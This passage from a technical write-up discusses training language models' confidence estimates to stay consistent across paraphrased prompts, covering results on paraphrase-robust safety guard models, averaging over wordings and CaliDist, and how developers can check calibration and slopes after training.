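The cause was a poor definition of "equivalent". Two changes to an image can be the same size in pixels, even though one leaves the digit the same and the other turns it into a different digit. A model trained to ignore only small changes may still react to larger harmless ones, but raising the limit teaches it to ignore changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this fault would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

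Much of this also applies to self-assessment. Prompts with similar meanings can differ in how likely the system is to succeed on them, and training it to give equal estimates in those cases creates errors that a test on the original wordings would miss. Identifying from the text alone which rewordings leave the system's chance of success unchanged would require much of the knowledge needed for good self-assessment.

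The trade-off is not inevitable for self-assessment, however, because a developer can measure success under each wording or apply the penalty only to confidence questions. The image results also came from a deliberate search for damaging changes, whereas ordinary paraphrases are not chosen to cause damage. When Tramèr and colleagues included small rotations and shifts known to be harmless in training, the resistant models agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

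### Safety classifiers trained on paraphrases

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used paraphrases to train a language model's estimates of its own success. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trains stated confidence, but its targets come from repeated answers to the same question. *RoParQ* (2025) and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) train on paraphrased questions, but to improve the models' answers. Their approach could make a model's success rates more similar across wordings before its confidence is trained.

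The closest evidence comes from guard models, which score how safe a chatbot's reply is. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) generated paraphrases of each reply, computed a common target from the guard model's own scores, and trained the model to move every score towards that target. They used no human labels for the training.

The choice of target mattered a great deal. Using the average score made verdicts very stable, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos call this robustness "in a trivial sense". Their preferred target usually leans towards the less safe scores. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, for example, the target is the 25th percentile. With this target, the results were:

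| Guard model | Average flip rate | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 51% → 18% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 45% → 25% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% → 15% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 28% → 9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35% → 7% | 0.483 → 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% → 16% | 0.483 → 0.444 |

The flip rate is the share of replies whose verdict changed under at least one paraphrase, averaged over replies the model had originally scored as unsafe, ambiguous and safe. It fell in all six models, and accuracy rose in five.

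The paper reports that calibration error fell by up to 40%, but the largest fall in its detailed results is 35%. The average error fell by 11%, and the error rose in both Granite models, which were well calibrated at the start. Training towards the average score left the mean calibration error unchanged at 0.273. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the cautious target than from consistency itself. Stability and calibration can improve together, but these results are weak evidence that one causes the other.

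Guard models are also an easier case, because the safety of a reply depends mostly on its meaning. Even so, some of the paraphrase pairs were doubtful. One reply said people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions", and its paraphrase said they "should go back to their own country". LLaMA Guard 8B scored these 0.50 and 0.02 before training, and 0.19 and 0.06 afterwards. The paraphrase is arguably more hostile, so some of the original gap may have been justified.

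### Averaging over wordings

A developer can also reduce the effect of wording without training, by asking the same question in several wordings and averaging the answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) averages a model's confidence in its chosen answer over several paraphrased templates. If each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the average of four has a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging doesn't remove overconfidence that all the wordings share, and it takes four requests instead of one.

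When averaging confidence estimates, the system should keep the user's wording of the task and vary only the confidence question. Different confidence questions about the same task have the same right answer, so averaging over them removes only error. Averaging over wordings of the task hides real differences in how well the system does on each wording, just as strict consistency does.

Variation between prompts can also contain useful information, which averaging discards. For *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) added misleading remarks to classification tasks, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. The more easily these remarks changed a model's answer, the more likely its original answer was to be wrong. CaliDist multiplies the model's original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the remarks change the answer or shift the confidence.

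Across seven benchmarks and six models, this cut the average calibration error from 23% to 7%. The factor can only lower confidence, so part of the gain probably comes from correcting general overconfidence. Instability is also linked to error, so if consistency training makes a model repeat the same wrong answer under every prompt, it removes variation that could have warned of the mistake.

### Checking the trained model

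After training the estimates, the developer first has to measure the system's success rates again, because the training can also change its answers. In Cacioli's experiment, trivia accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so the old success rates would be the wrong standard for the new estimates.

For the check, the developer can reuse the joint report described earlier, which gives the spread across equivalent wordings, the slope of changes and the Brier score. The check should use wordings and whole topics that were absent from training.

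One slope is not enough. A penalty with λ = 1 can halve the response to wordings that differ in difficulty while leaving the response to different tasks intact. The developer should therefore calculate the two slopes separately:

| Spread across equivalent wordings | Slope between tasks | Slope between wordings of unequal difficulty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The training worked as intended |
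| Falls | Unchanged | Falls | The penalty covered wordings that were not equivalent |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The penalty is too strong, or the data lack varied difficulty |
| Falls only on training wordings | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model learned those particular wordings |

Counting how many different confidence values the model uses, as Wang and colleagues do, also helps. The count is easy to compute, and a sharp drop in it is an early sign of collapse, but the values can be uninformative even when there are many of them.

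The new wordings should differ in style from those used in training. Pinneri and Louizos tested their guard models on replies rewritten as legal language, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. Flip rates fell in 14 of 18 comparisons and rose in four. Three of the four increases were for replies the models had originally scored as clearly safe, where a changed verdict is a more serious failure than in an ambiguous case.

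Finally, the comparison should include a model trained with λ = 0, because the ordinary loss may already provide enough stability. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), adding a consistency penalty to a text classifier left its consistency almost unchanged on one dataset (89.4% to 89.0%) and lowered it on another (66.5% to 58.8%). The extra examples came from swapping, deleting and repeating words, which may have added noise. The developer should test several values of λ and choose the one with the best Brier score on the unseen tasks, provided both slopes remain acceptable.
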